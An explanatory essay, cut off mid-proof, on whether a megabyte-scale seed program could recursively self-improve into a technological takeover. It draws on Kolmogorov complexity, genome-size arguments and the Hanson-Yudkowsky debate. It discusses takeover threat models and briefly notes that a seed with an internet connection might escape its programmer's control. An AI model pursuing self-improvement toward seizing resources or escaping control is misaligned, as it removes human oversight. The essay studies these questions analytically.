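# Could a short program start a technological takeover, and would knowing the program mean understanding it?

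## The claim and the five questions inside it

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a short program running on an ordinary computer could in principle start a process of self-improvement that ends in a takeover. A takeover is the point at which the process, rather than people, controls the world's technology and resources. The program need not do anything impressive at first, but it must improve itself or build better successors that do the same, with no stopping point set by its designer. "Short" means at most about a megabyte of source code, roughly as much text as a long novel. "Ordinary" means a machine that a private person can buy, such as a desktop computer with one gaming graphics card. Such a starting program is called a seed.

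Other writers deny that a megabyte of code would be enough. A separate dispute is whether someone with the program's full text would know what it would become or be able to stop it.

### Origins

The idea of a small beginning comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated the work needed to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years. They would produce roughly a billion digits, or some 125 megabytes if the digits are binary, which is over a hundred times too long to count as short. Turing proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

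Turing called this a hope. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, remarked that nobody yet knew how large a program must be to be able to learn. Attempts at self-improving systems had stopped improving so regularly that sceptics called the belief in unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

Turing also considered runaway growth in ideas, which he compared to a chain reaction in nuclear fuel. In a pile of fuel below a certain size, the disturbance from a stray neutron dies away, but in a larger pile it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be like those few, but did not claim to have an argument that it could.

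In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The argument also requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine, a premise the philosopher David Chalmers later made explicit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites that premise and distinguishes software that gets better from software that "gets better at getting better", which Good's explosion would require.

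Good's argument starts from a machine that is already cleverer than everyone, so it has no bearing on how long the first program must be. He also believed that the machine's designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. He said this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote this remark tend to leave out the condition, as Yampolskiy does.

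The word "seed" came later. In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI* (1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on AI risk, claimed to have invented the term and defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site for such topics, gives a looser definition, in which the program probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites itself without human help. A program that already understands its own code is much more advanced than one that starts with minimal intelligence. Neither definition limits the program's length, and a seed AI could take up many gigabytes, so a claim about a *short* seed is stronger than one about seed AIs in general.

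### Five questions

Nobody has to accept or reject the claim whole. It contains five questions.

1. Does such a program exist? That is, would some text of a megabyte or less start the process, given unlimited time and memory?
2. Would it run fast enough on ordinary hardware?
3. Could anyone find it?
4. Would the people who had it understand what it becomes, well enough to predict what it will do, say why, and change it with effects they foresaw?
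5. Could they control it, meaning keep its behaviour within limits of their choosing, whether or not they understood it?

The weakest claim is that such a program exists among all possible texts, which can be true even if nobody ever writes it down. One argument for it is that a program that tries and tests all other programs in order would itself be short. Finding the program is much harder. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ different files of exactly one megabyte, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Yampolskiy describes a method that searches all source code up to some size for whatever provably improves on the current version. It is bound to succeed if a solution exists, but it needs far too much computation to be practical.

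An example from Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the true laws of physics take about 500 bits to write out as equations. That figure is a guess, and the example would work equally well with a few thousand. A program that applied those laws from the beginning of time, on a machine with unlimited memory, would simulate everything that ever happens, including every civilization that spreads across its galaxy and every machine it builds. If any of those civilizations loses control of its world to its own machines, then a program thousands of times shorter than a megabyte leads to a simulated technological takeover.

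Such a program exists if physics is computable and its laws are short. Running it at a useful speed is hopeless, because it simulates all of space and every branch of quantum mechanics, and no computer inside our universe could hold that simulation. Nobody has found the program, because physicists do not have the complete laws. Even someone with those laws and a finished run would still need to locate the interesting part. Yudkowsky estimates that pointing to Earth among all the branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms. Knowing the program would not mean understanding it, because a physicist who had memorized all 500 bits still could not predict what any of the simulated civilizations would do next.

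Control is the odd case. In one variant of the story, the programmer flashes a problem across the simulated sky and threatens to destroy that universe if the answer is wrong. He has a crude form of control, since he can delete what he does not understand, but only because the civilization is sealed off from the outside world. He might not have that control over a seed with an internet connection.

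Someone can also have a much smaller program and still not understand it. Turing put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. But he gave out only the replies, so his challenge is evidence about inferring how a program works without seeing it. Whether *reading* a short program is enough to understand it is a harder question.

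### How to measure the length of a program

Existence is a question about length, and mathematicians have an exact measure for it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently between 1964 and 1966. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$:

$$K_L(x) = \min\{\,|p| : L(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $L$ is the programming language, $p$ ranges over programs in that language, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that needs a trillion years counts the same as one of the same length that finishes in a second. A result about Kolmogorov complexity can therefore establish whether a short program exists without establishing how fast it runs.

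The Python program `print("7"*1000000)` prints a million sevens in a row and is 18 characters, or 144 bits, long. Printing a billion sevens would take only three more characters. For a million digits from rolls of a fair ten-sided die, there is almost certainly no such short program, and the program has to contain the digits in some form. Each digit holds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so the program is about 3.3 million bits, or 415 kilobytes, long.

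Most objects have no description much shorter than themselves, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but only $2^{n-c}-1$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. With $c = 10$, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. If there is a short seed, what it produces is one of the rare exceptions.

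The example also shows that a megabyte is not especially small, since it can hold more than two million random digits. It therefore has room for a lot of specific knowledge as well as general rules.

A string that looks random may still have a short program, though. The first million digits of $\pi$ show no obvious pattern, yet a few lines of code generate them. No general method can tell the two cases apart, because no program computes $K$. Bédard gives the proof. Suppose that a program $M$ could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then use $M$ to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If $M$ and the surrounding instructions take 10,000 bits, and writing down the number one million adds about 40, the second program is about 10,040 bits long. It would print a string that no program under a million bits can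 print, which is a contradiction, so $M$ cannot exist. (If $M$ is longer, a larger threshold gives the same result.) So although someone can prove that a short program for a task exists by producing it, years of searching without finding one prove very little.

The definition mentions a language, and one might worry that everything depends on it. It mostly does not. Suppose that the shortest Python program for $x$ has length $K_{\text{Python}}(x)$. Put in front of it an interpreter for Python written in another language, LISP. The result is a LISP program that outputs $x$, so

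$$K_{\text{LISP}}(x) \le K_{\text{Python}}(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is essentially the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction. The constant depends on the two languages and is the same for every $x$, whether $x$ is a shopping list or a superintelligence. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's own expectation that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands. Next to the eight million bits in a megabyte, hundreds are nothing.

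The word "reasonable" matters because the theorem puts no limit on $c$. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language that is identical to an existing one except that a single very short program triggers a chosen long one. The long program could be a seed of any size, and in that language it would be only a few bits long. The theorem would still hold, because $c$ would be large enough to cover the seed's original length, but the claim that the seed is short would be worthless.

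### What to count

The count should therefore include the interpreter, or use a language that nobody designed for the seed. The second is the natural choice in practice, because a normal Python installation with its libraries takes up tens of megabytes, and it would be odd to count all of that when a given program never uses most of it. But the count should include any library that does the essential work.

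Data that comes with the program raises the same problem. Chaitin, in *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory*, counts both parts: eight bits for each character of code, plus every bit of data that the code reads from the same tape. The alternative is to treat the data as given. Conditional complexity, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it has $y$ to hand for free. Both are legitimate, and up to a small correction a chain rule connects them:

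$$K(x, y) \approx K(y) + K(x \mid y)$$

If $y$ is a library of human writing and $x$ is a system trained on it, the program that produces $x$ from $y$ may be very short, even though the library and the system together are not. "A short program could do this given most of what people have written" is a different claim from "a short program could do this", and it is much easier to believe.

A program that calls a trained model is a more extreme case. Forty lines of code can send a question to a large language model, run whatever code comes back, and repeat. Nearly all the ability is in the model, which someone else built at great expense. The script still meets the megabyte limit, because the limit applies only to source code and not to data, models or services. Whether the script counts as a seed in an interesting sense is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about short programs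 is over what to count as part of the program.

The last item is the world itself, which nobody can put in a file. Without input or a source of true randomness, a program can never raise its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a small amount, however long it runs. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't follow that such a program can't become more intelligent, since adding random bits also raises complexity without adding intelligence. He seems right about mathematics, which a closed system can work out without input. But a takeover also requires facts about Earth, such as where the factories are and who holds the passwords, and a short seed would have to collect these from the outside world after it started.

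This accounting rests on a distinction between a learning algorithm and a learned model. The learning algorithm is the fixed procedure that turns data or experience into a trained system. The learned model is the result, which in a neural network is its weights, the numbers that training sets. A training program of a few kilobytes can produce a network with seven billion weights, which fill 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording make a similar point with a network whose recipe takes fewer than 100 lines. The weights have hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the algorithm, the data and any random numbers combined, because running the program again with the same inputs reproduces them. But Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a description, so this does not make the 14 gigabytes any easier to read.

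Turing drew the same distinction when he explained how learning can change a machine's rules if fixed rules describe everything the machine will ever do. He said that the fixed rules stay as they are, while learning changes more modest rules that hold only for a time. He expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought this would be most true late in the machine's education, even when it had grown from a child program with a well-tried design.

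## The case that a short program would be enough

The simplest argument that a short program would be enough describes a procedure for finding an intelligent program and measures the length of that procedure. Other arguments start from the human genome, the theory of machines that build machines, and the evolution of people by natural selection, which has no foresight. Only the first argument gives a length under a megabyte, and it ignores how long the procedure would take to run.

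### Searching for a superintelligence

Suppose some program, of any length, is a superintelligence, meaning it far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Then a search program can produce it as follows.

1. Go through all possible programs in order of length.
2. Give each one a set of hard questions and a fixed, very generous number of steps in which to answer.
3. Check the answers.
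4. Run the first program that gets enough of them right.

The search limits how many steps each program runs because some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them beforehand. Listing programs in order takes a few lines of code, so nearly all of the search program's length is in the questions and the code that checks the answers. If those fit into a megabyte, so does the search program, and the Kolmogorov complexity of whatever it finds is at most about a megabyte, even if the program it finds fills many gigabytes.

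The search program has to mark answers that it could not have produced, which is possible because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. It can multiply two large prime numbers, give the program being tested the product to factor, and check the reply with one multiplication. It can also set mathematical statements to prove, since a few hundred lines of code can check every step of a formal proof, even one that took people centuries to find. The limit on steps matters here too, because with unlimited time a stupid program could pass by trying every possible answer until one worked.

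A more serious worry is that the search returns the *shortest* program that passes, which may be good at the test and at nothing else. If every question is about factoring, the search will return a factoring program, and if there are only a few fixed questions, it may return a program that contains the answers. Supporters can respond by having the search program generate a huge number of varied questions, so that storing the answers would take more space than working them out. For example, it could generate random short programs, treat each one as a small world, and score each candidate on how well it does across all of them. Such a test would probably fit easily in a megabyte. Still, nobody has shown that only a superintelligence could pass it, so the bound depends on a judgement about tests as well as on mathematics.

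If that judgement is right, a short seed exists, given unlimited time and memory, and the answer to the first of the five questions is yes. The argument doesn't help answer the other four. The search would take impractically long, and the winning program would start with a lot of mathematical knowledge and no information about Earth. The test also selects only for ability, and a test for good intentions might be far longer.

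Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives an evolutionary version of this argument. A program defines an artificial biology, puts $10^{44}$ organisms (one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth) through a tournament, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the tournament's code.

Some critics argue that a program without outside input can never get better at mathematics. They cite the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. A program can solve it for all programs up to some length only if that length is at most the solver's own complexity plus a small constant. Yudkowsky replies that real programs are far below this limit, so they have plenty of room to improve. He would be astonished, for example, by a 500-state Turing machine (a very simple kind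 of computer) that solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

### A mistaken argument from unprovability

Another argument for a small seed uses a theorem of Chaitin's, and it fails. Choose a consistent set of axioms, such as the usual ones for arithmetic, and a programming language. Chaitin showed that there is a number $L$ such that the axioms cannot prove

$$K(s) > L$$

for any particular string $s$. The proof works like the earlier one that no program computes $K$, except that the program searches through all possible proofs for one that some string has complexity above $L$, and then prints that string.

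One informal estimate puts $L$ for arithmetic and Python at under a few kilobytes. Nobody could ever prove that a seed needs more than a few hundred kilobytes, but that doesn't mean a seed of that size is probably enough.

But the theorem limits only what people can prove about complexity, not complexity itself. If someone tosses a coin 80 million times and records the results in a ten-megabyte file, the chance that any program more than 100 bits shorter than the file prints it is less than one in $2^{100}$, by the counting argument in the previous section. A program that prints the file almost certainly has to be about ten megabytes long, yet nobody can prove from these axioms that it has to be longer than a few kilobytes. Proofs of high complexity would be missing whether the smallest seed took up ten kilobytes or ten gigabytes, so their absence is no evidence about the seed's size.

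The theorem makes things harder for sceptics, because they cannot prove from these axioms, for any particular working system, that no program under a megabyte would output it.

### The human genome

The human genome offers a bound from something that has already worked. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, so it holds two bits per pair:

$$3.1\times10^{9}\times 2 = 6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{megabytes}$$

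Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome with the wiring of the brain. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Saying where one connection goes means picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$, which takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. Listing all the connections would therefore take

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

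or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter of it were about the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck".

The human genome therefore cannot be a list of connections and must contain rules for growing them. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to list every connection. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm has only 302 neurons, so a full table of which neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, yet it produces a brain with hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

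A very short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Zador's more interesting example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This is the search argument again, with Go as the test.

Researchers can test whether short rules can produce *useful* wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a large artificial network on a task, and with it a much smaller "genomic" network that takes the labels of any two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. In each round, they trained the large network a little, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and then rebuilt the large one from the small one's output. At the end, they measured how well the rebuilt network performed the task before any further training.

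| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of the ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider (a video game) | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to full | full |
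| HalfCheetah (a simulated running animal) | not given | 4.9-fold | close to full | full |

Shuffling the weights for the digit task reduced the score to chance, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged, not just their typical sizes.

These results support the genome argument, but the compression they show is far less than 600,000-fold. It also varies greatly between tasks and is smallest for the most body-like one. Some of the compression may be possible only because artificial networks usually have more weights than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that a standard method can delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss. But the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons it has to label, so much larger networks could in principle be compressed by much larger ratios.

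The small networks sometimes captured general knowledge too. A network compressed on photographs learned to read house numbers as fast as one that started with a copy of all the original weights. But one compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing slightly slower than a network starting from nothing.

A more recent paper, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), examines how the rules grow with the task, using networks built from repeated modules for memory tasks. In one task, the network sees a stream of ones and zeros and has to say whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every $n$ up to $N$. When the researchers trained the connections between modules directly, the number of trained parameters grew in proportion to $N$ and to the square of the module size. When a small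 network generated those connections, its parameter count stayed almost constant as $N$ increased. This result supports the case for short seeds, but each harder version of the task only adds another step to an easier one, so the task suits a repeating rule unusually well. It is much less clear that running a company or designing a chip has that kind of structure.

None of this makes the rules easy to find. Shuvaev and colleagues had a full-size network for the small one to imitate, whereas someone looking for a seed has no finished superintelligence to compress. Searching directly for growth rules can work on a small scale. In *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026), simulated animals evolved to collect food, and either compact growth rules or a full table of connections described their brains. After 1,000 generations, the best animals collected 3,802 pieces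 of food on average with growth rules and 1,388 with tables. But the human genome came from a far larger search, which Zador describes as drawing on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

### Does the genome count leave too much out?

A genome can't produce a person by itself. It needs a cell to read it and a mother's body for the embryo to grow in, and the resulting person needs a culture to learn from if they are going to build computers. If the cell, the body and the culture contain most of the information required, 775 megabytes is a large underestimate.

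The cell acts as the interpreter, which counts toward the program's length if it does the essential work, as discussed in the previous section. The cell does a lot of work, but it probably holds little information that is specific to human thought. The cells of people and mice run on nearly the same chemistry, and most of the difference between a person and a mouse is in the DNA. Physics also does work that the genome doesn't have to describe, such as folding a protein into its shape. A programmer who wanted to copy this process would have to simulate the physics or find a substitute. The laws of physics may take little code to write, so this affects the program's running time more than its length.

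The objection that a short program would also need experience is harder to dismiss. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the genome as a growth program that the brain's own activity and experience complete. Zador gives the example of young rats, which form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest. The ability to make maps is therefore innate, but the content of each map comes from the place they explore. A short program would also need to get this kind of information from outside itself.

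Supporters can reply that people created culture without having any to start with, so a complete recipe for culture need not contain it. This is a good argument that the program could be short, but creating culture took a whole species many thousands of years. It would be quicker to let the seed read what people have already written. That supports only the weaker claim that a short program would be enough if it had a large library, but this claim is more relevant to a seed with an internet connection.

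### From 775 megabytes to one

Even if the genome count leaves nothing out, the genome is 775 times too large to meet the definition of "short". Whatever matters for intelligence would have to compress to about 0.13% of the genome's size.

That isn't absurd, because much of the genome concerns livers and bones, and a genome's length is a poor guide to what the animal needs. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than forty times the size of ours. The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to narrow the figure down in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nielsen assumed for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. At one bit per letter, that is as much information as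 25 million words of English, about thirty times the length of the King James Bible.

The estimate of 125 million bits is still about sixteen times too large for a one-megabyte seed, and it measures only the complexity of a human brain given a chimpanzee brain, in the sense of the previous section. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought are in the difference between the two, but he accepts that they might be in the part we share with chimpanzees. He also thinks that the estimate could be far too high, if most of those bits only fine-tune minor details. The genome therefore makes a seed of a few hundred megabytes look plausible, but a one-megabyte seed requires the further assumption that most of the brain's genetic description is detail a programmer could leave out.

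Some evidence for that assumption comes from an experiment on ferrets published in 2000. A team led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part then developed structures like those of the visual cortex, with groups of cells that respond to particular orientations. The ferrets could use it to tell where a light was flashing. This suggests that different parts of the brain learn in much the same way, so one description might cover many of them. Nielsen cautions that the new structures were more disorderly than normal ones, and that the tests of the ferrets' sight were very crude.

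The AI researcher Marvin Minsky took the opposite view, that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures. People in all cultures also share many specific behaviours, such as music and swearing, which suggests that evolution built in many separate pieces. Nielsen finds this unconvincing, because a few principles could produce all that variety, much as gravity alone accounts for the different motions of planets and comets. His comparison shows that Minsky's conclusion doesn't follow from the anatomy, but neither it nor the evidence he gives settles whether the brain has such principles.

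Nielsen favours a simple algorithm, mainly because he thinks optimistic researchers discover more. That is a reason to look for one, but not evidence that one exists. Even so, he doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. His doubt is compatible with a short seed, because a thousand lines of forty characters take up only 40 kilobytes, while a megabyte has room for 25,000 such lines.

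### Machines that build better machines

So far the target has been a mind at least as capable as a human's. A seed program could start out much less capable than that if it can build something better than itself.

There is an old reason to doubt that a machine can build another as complicated as itself. The builder seems to need a description of the product plus the tools to make it, so it should be more complicated than the product. Each generation would then be simpler than the last, yet living things have become more complicated over time. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this puzzle in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, later published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it can pick up and join together.

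His solution, in modern notation, has a constructor $A$ that can build any machine $X$ from a description $\Phi(X)$. A second device, $B$, copies descriptions without interpreting them. A controller, $C$, has $A$ build the machine and $B$ copy the description, then attaches the copy to the new machine. If the description is $\Phi(A+B+C)$, the result is a complete copy of the original, with its own description.

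If the description also includes another device $D$, the machine with description $\Phi(A+B+C+D)$ still reproduces, however complicated $D$ is. A random change to the part of the description that covers $D$ passes to all later generations without damaging the machinery for reproduction. Descendants can therefore be more complicated than their ancestors. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann concluded that machines must reach a threshold of complexity to evolve in this way. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves within a formal model that such a threshold exists and that most self-reproducing systems become less complex from parent to offspring.

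A finite machine can be the ancestor of machines more complicated than itself, which removes one objection in principle to the idea that a short program would be enough. But this shows only that growth is possible. McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, notes that such a family of self-reproducing machines is necessary but not sufficient for Darwinian selection. In software, a program far under a megabyte can copy itself with inherited changes, but something else has to make those changes add up to greater ability.

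Von Neumann also warned against choosing parts that are too large. If the elementary parts are like whole living organisms, he said, the problem disappears without being solved. A forty-line script that gets its intelligence from a large language model avoids the problem in the same way.

### How clever must the seed be?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that a seed might need surprisingly little skill. Natural selection produced human intelligence from random mutation, recombination and differences in survival, without foresight or any model of the world. So an unsophisticated process can in principle design a human-level mind. The rules of such a process would fit on a page, but the full program would also have to include a world for the organisms to live in.

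Natural selection made up for its lack of skill with quantity. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that it went through $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ organisms before reaching humans. Even that may understate how much search is required, because people can only find themselves on a planet where the search succeeded and can't tell how many other planets it failed on. Programs that imitate evolution have designed good radio antennas, but in 2013 they were far from designing a spider's brain.

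Yudkowsky argues that a seed could work because there is a wide range of possible designers between blind evolution and human engineers. A program might be less clever than an engineer but try many more designs, and try far fewer designs than evolution but choose them better. A self-improving program could also use each improvement immediately in its search for the next, whereas natural selection could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation.

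He also gives the best objection. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can be applied to itself to produce a faster compiler, but applying it again gains almost nothing. Similarly, mice that tried to modify mice would hardly do better than chance. With any practical amount of computation, a program may contribute little to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people can, and until then people would have to improve it.

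Yudkowsky's median estimate was that a seed needs to be much better than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but can be significantly less capable than a fast computer version of von Neumann working on many problems in parallel. He said he based this mostly on ignorance, and the estimate is about skill rather than program length. If the threshold is near the bottom of his range, a megabyte is probably plenty. If a seed has to be a competent computer scientist, its minimum length depends on how far someone can compress such a mind, and the evidence from the genome is consistent with one megabyte or several hundred.

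## The case that a short program would fall short

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small seed program could rapidly become powerful on its own, because he thinks most of a mind's ability comes from knowledge and specialised skills that build up slowly. In 2008 he debated this with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

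Other sceptics rely on the poor record of self-improving programs, theorems about Kolmogorov complexity, or the difficulty of the problems an AI would have to solve.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that builds tools for building better tools, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to improve the work of the people who improve computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few others saw so early what computers would be for. Yet the team's tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

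Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop, in which engineers use better tools to build better tools, was not recursive enough because the tools did not improve the engineers' brains.

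Hanson applies the same view to minds. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Innovation elsewhere mostly comes in small steps. The speed of the best locomotive, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and its biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Hanson said he might change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence that the architecture of human brains differs in important ways from that of other primates' brains.

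Yudkowsky thinks intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. In his view, a mind is intelligent because it can learn many things, whether or not it knows them yet. He also argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that a machine could far surpass us just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he can tell a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

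Hanson has the stronger argument in that exchange, since a list of flaws isn't a method for fixing them. But his view is a weaker objection to a *short* program than it seems. If each small insight takes ten lines of code, a megabyte holds about 2,500 of them. A million facts of fifty characters each would take 50 megabytes, but a seed could read those after it starts.

So Hanson's view is compatible with a short seed, but it implies that the seed would stay weak until it had collected a great deal of content, which other people's systems would be collecting at the same time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, to start doubling every few months sometime in the next few centuries. But he denies that one small project would reach such fast growth far ahead of everyone else.

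### EURISKO and the "bootstrap fallacy"

Both sides of the debate cite a program called EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Lenat's earlier program AM had explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, for forming new concepts and judging which were interesting. It made promising discoveries at first, then stalled as it used up what its heuristics could find. EURISKO could also revise its heuristics. It won tournaments of a war game with tactics that no human player had thought of, but it too stopped improving.

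Lenat concluded that programs like EURISKO stall because they know too little, since the more a learner knows, the faster it can learn more. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write common sense into a database by hand. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, he said that the lack of "the millions of pieces of general knowledge we all share" held AI back. Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO instead lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search.

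Cyc did not prove Lenat right. By 2011 Hanson conceded that it still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might need more content or a different kind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that assesses the debate in hindsight, lists Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cyc among the predictions that are relatively easy to judge. But a commenter there credits Hanson on the larger question of whether human content matters, because the machine-learning systems then causing excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts. Programs that taught themselves games were the exception.

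Hanson and Yudkowsky both seem to have been partly right. Content matters enormously, as Hanson said, but nobody had to write it in by hand. A fairly short learning algorithm extracts it from text, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by being able to learn many things. Progress since the debate also fits both views on insights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the language model GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred little ways, yet both models use the same simple network design, the transformer.

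Hall examines whether failures like EURISKO's show that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". Self-improvement had been a topic in AI since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. For decades afterwards, programs that learned from experience could do so only in an area chosen in advance, while more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Research on programs that write programs mostly died out in the 1980s. Its main survivor, genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, reached a similar limit to EURISKO's.

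Sceptics also have a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Any learner needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some patterns over others, because countless patterns fit whatever it has seen. A strong bias lets it learn quickly but only across a narrow range of problems, while a weak bias lets it learn more generally but too slowly to be useful. Sceptics conclude that every usable learner is limited. They can add that no known animal improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and even a mind that could build its own equal might be unable to build anything better.

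Hall nevertheless thinks the sceptics are wrong. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by their reasoning it should have stopped advancing at single-celled life. He finds science the most convincing example. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the community tries many different biases, and eventually someone's fits the problem. He sees no upper bound on what such a community can learn. If we can build a machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them.

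His conclusion is still a reason to doubt a sudden takeover. He expects any takeoff to be slower than many people imagine, because human-level AIs couldn't improve themselves without limit until many of them had reached the level of research scientists. That would require more computing and more time, but not a longer program, since one program can run in many copies with different settings.

Past attempts show that having a program repeatedly rewrite its own rules isn't enough by itself, and that clever people can work on the problem for decades without solving it. More recent programs that rewrite their own code have got further, but they do it by calling large trained models. Still, failed attempts can't rule out the existence of a short seed.

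### Legg's theorem

A general impossibility result would worry the supporters more. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved something that looks like one. He asked whether a simple program could learn to predict everything up to some high level of complexity.

In his setting, a predictor $p$ reads the first digits of an endless sequence of ones and zeros and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. It has as much time, memory and data as it likes. Legg's theorem states that if $p$ learns every sequence $\omega$ whose Kolmogorov complexity $K(\omega)$ is at most $n$ bits, then

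$$K(p) \ge n - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on neither $p$ nor $n$. To learn everything up to a million bits of complexity, a predictor must itself have a complexity of about a million bits.

The proof builds a sequence that always contradicts the predictor:

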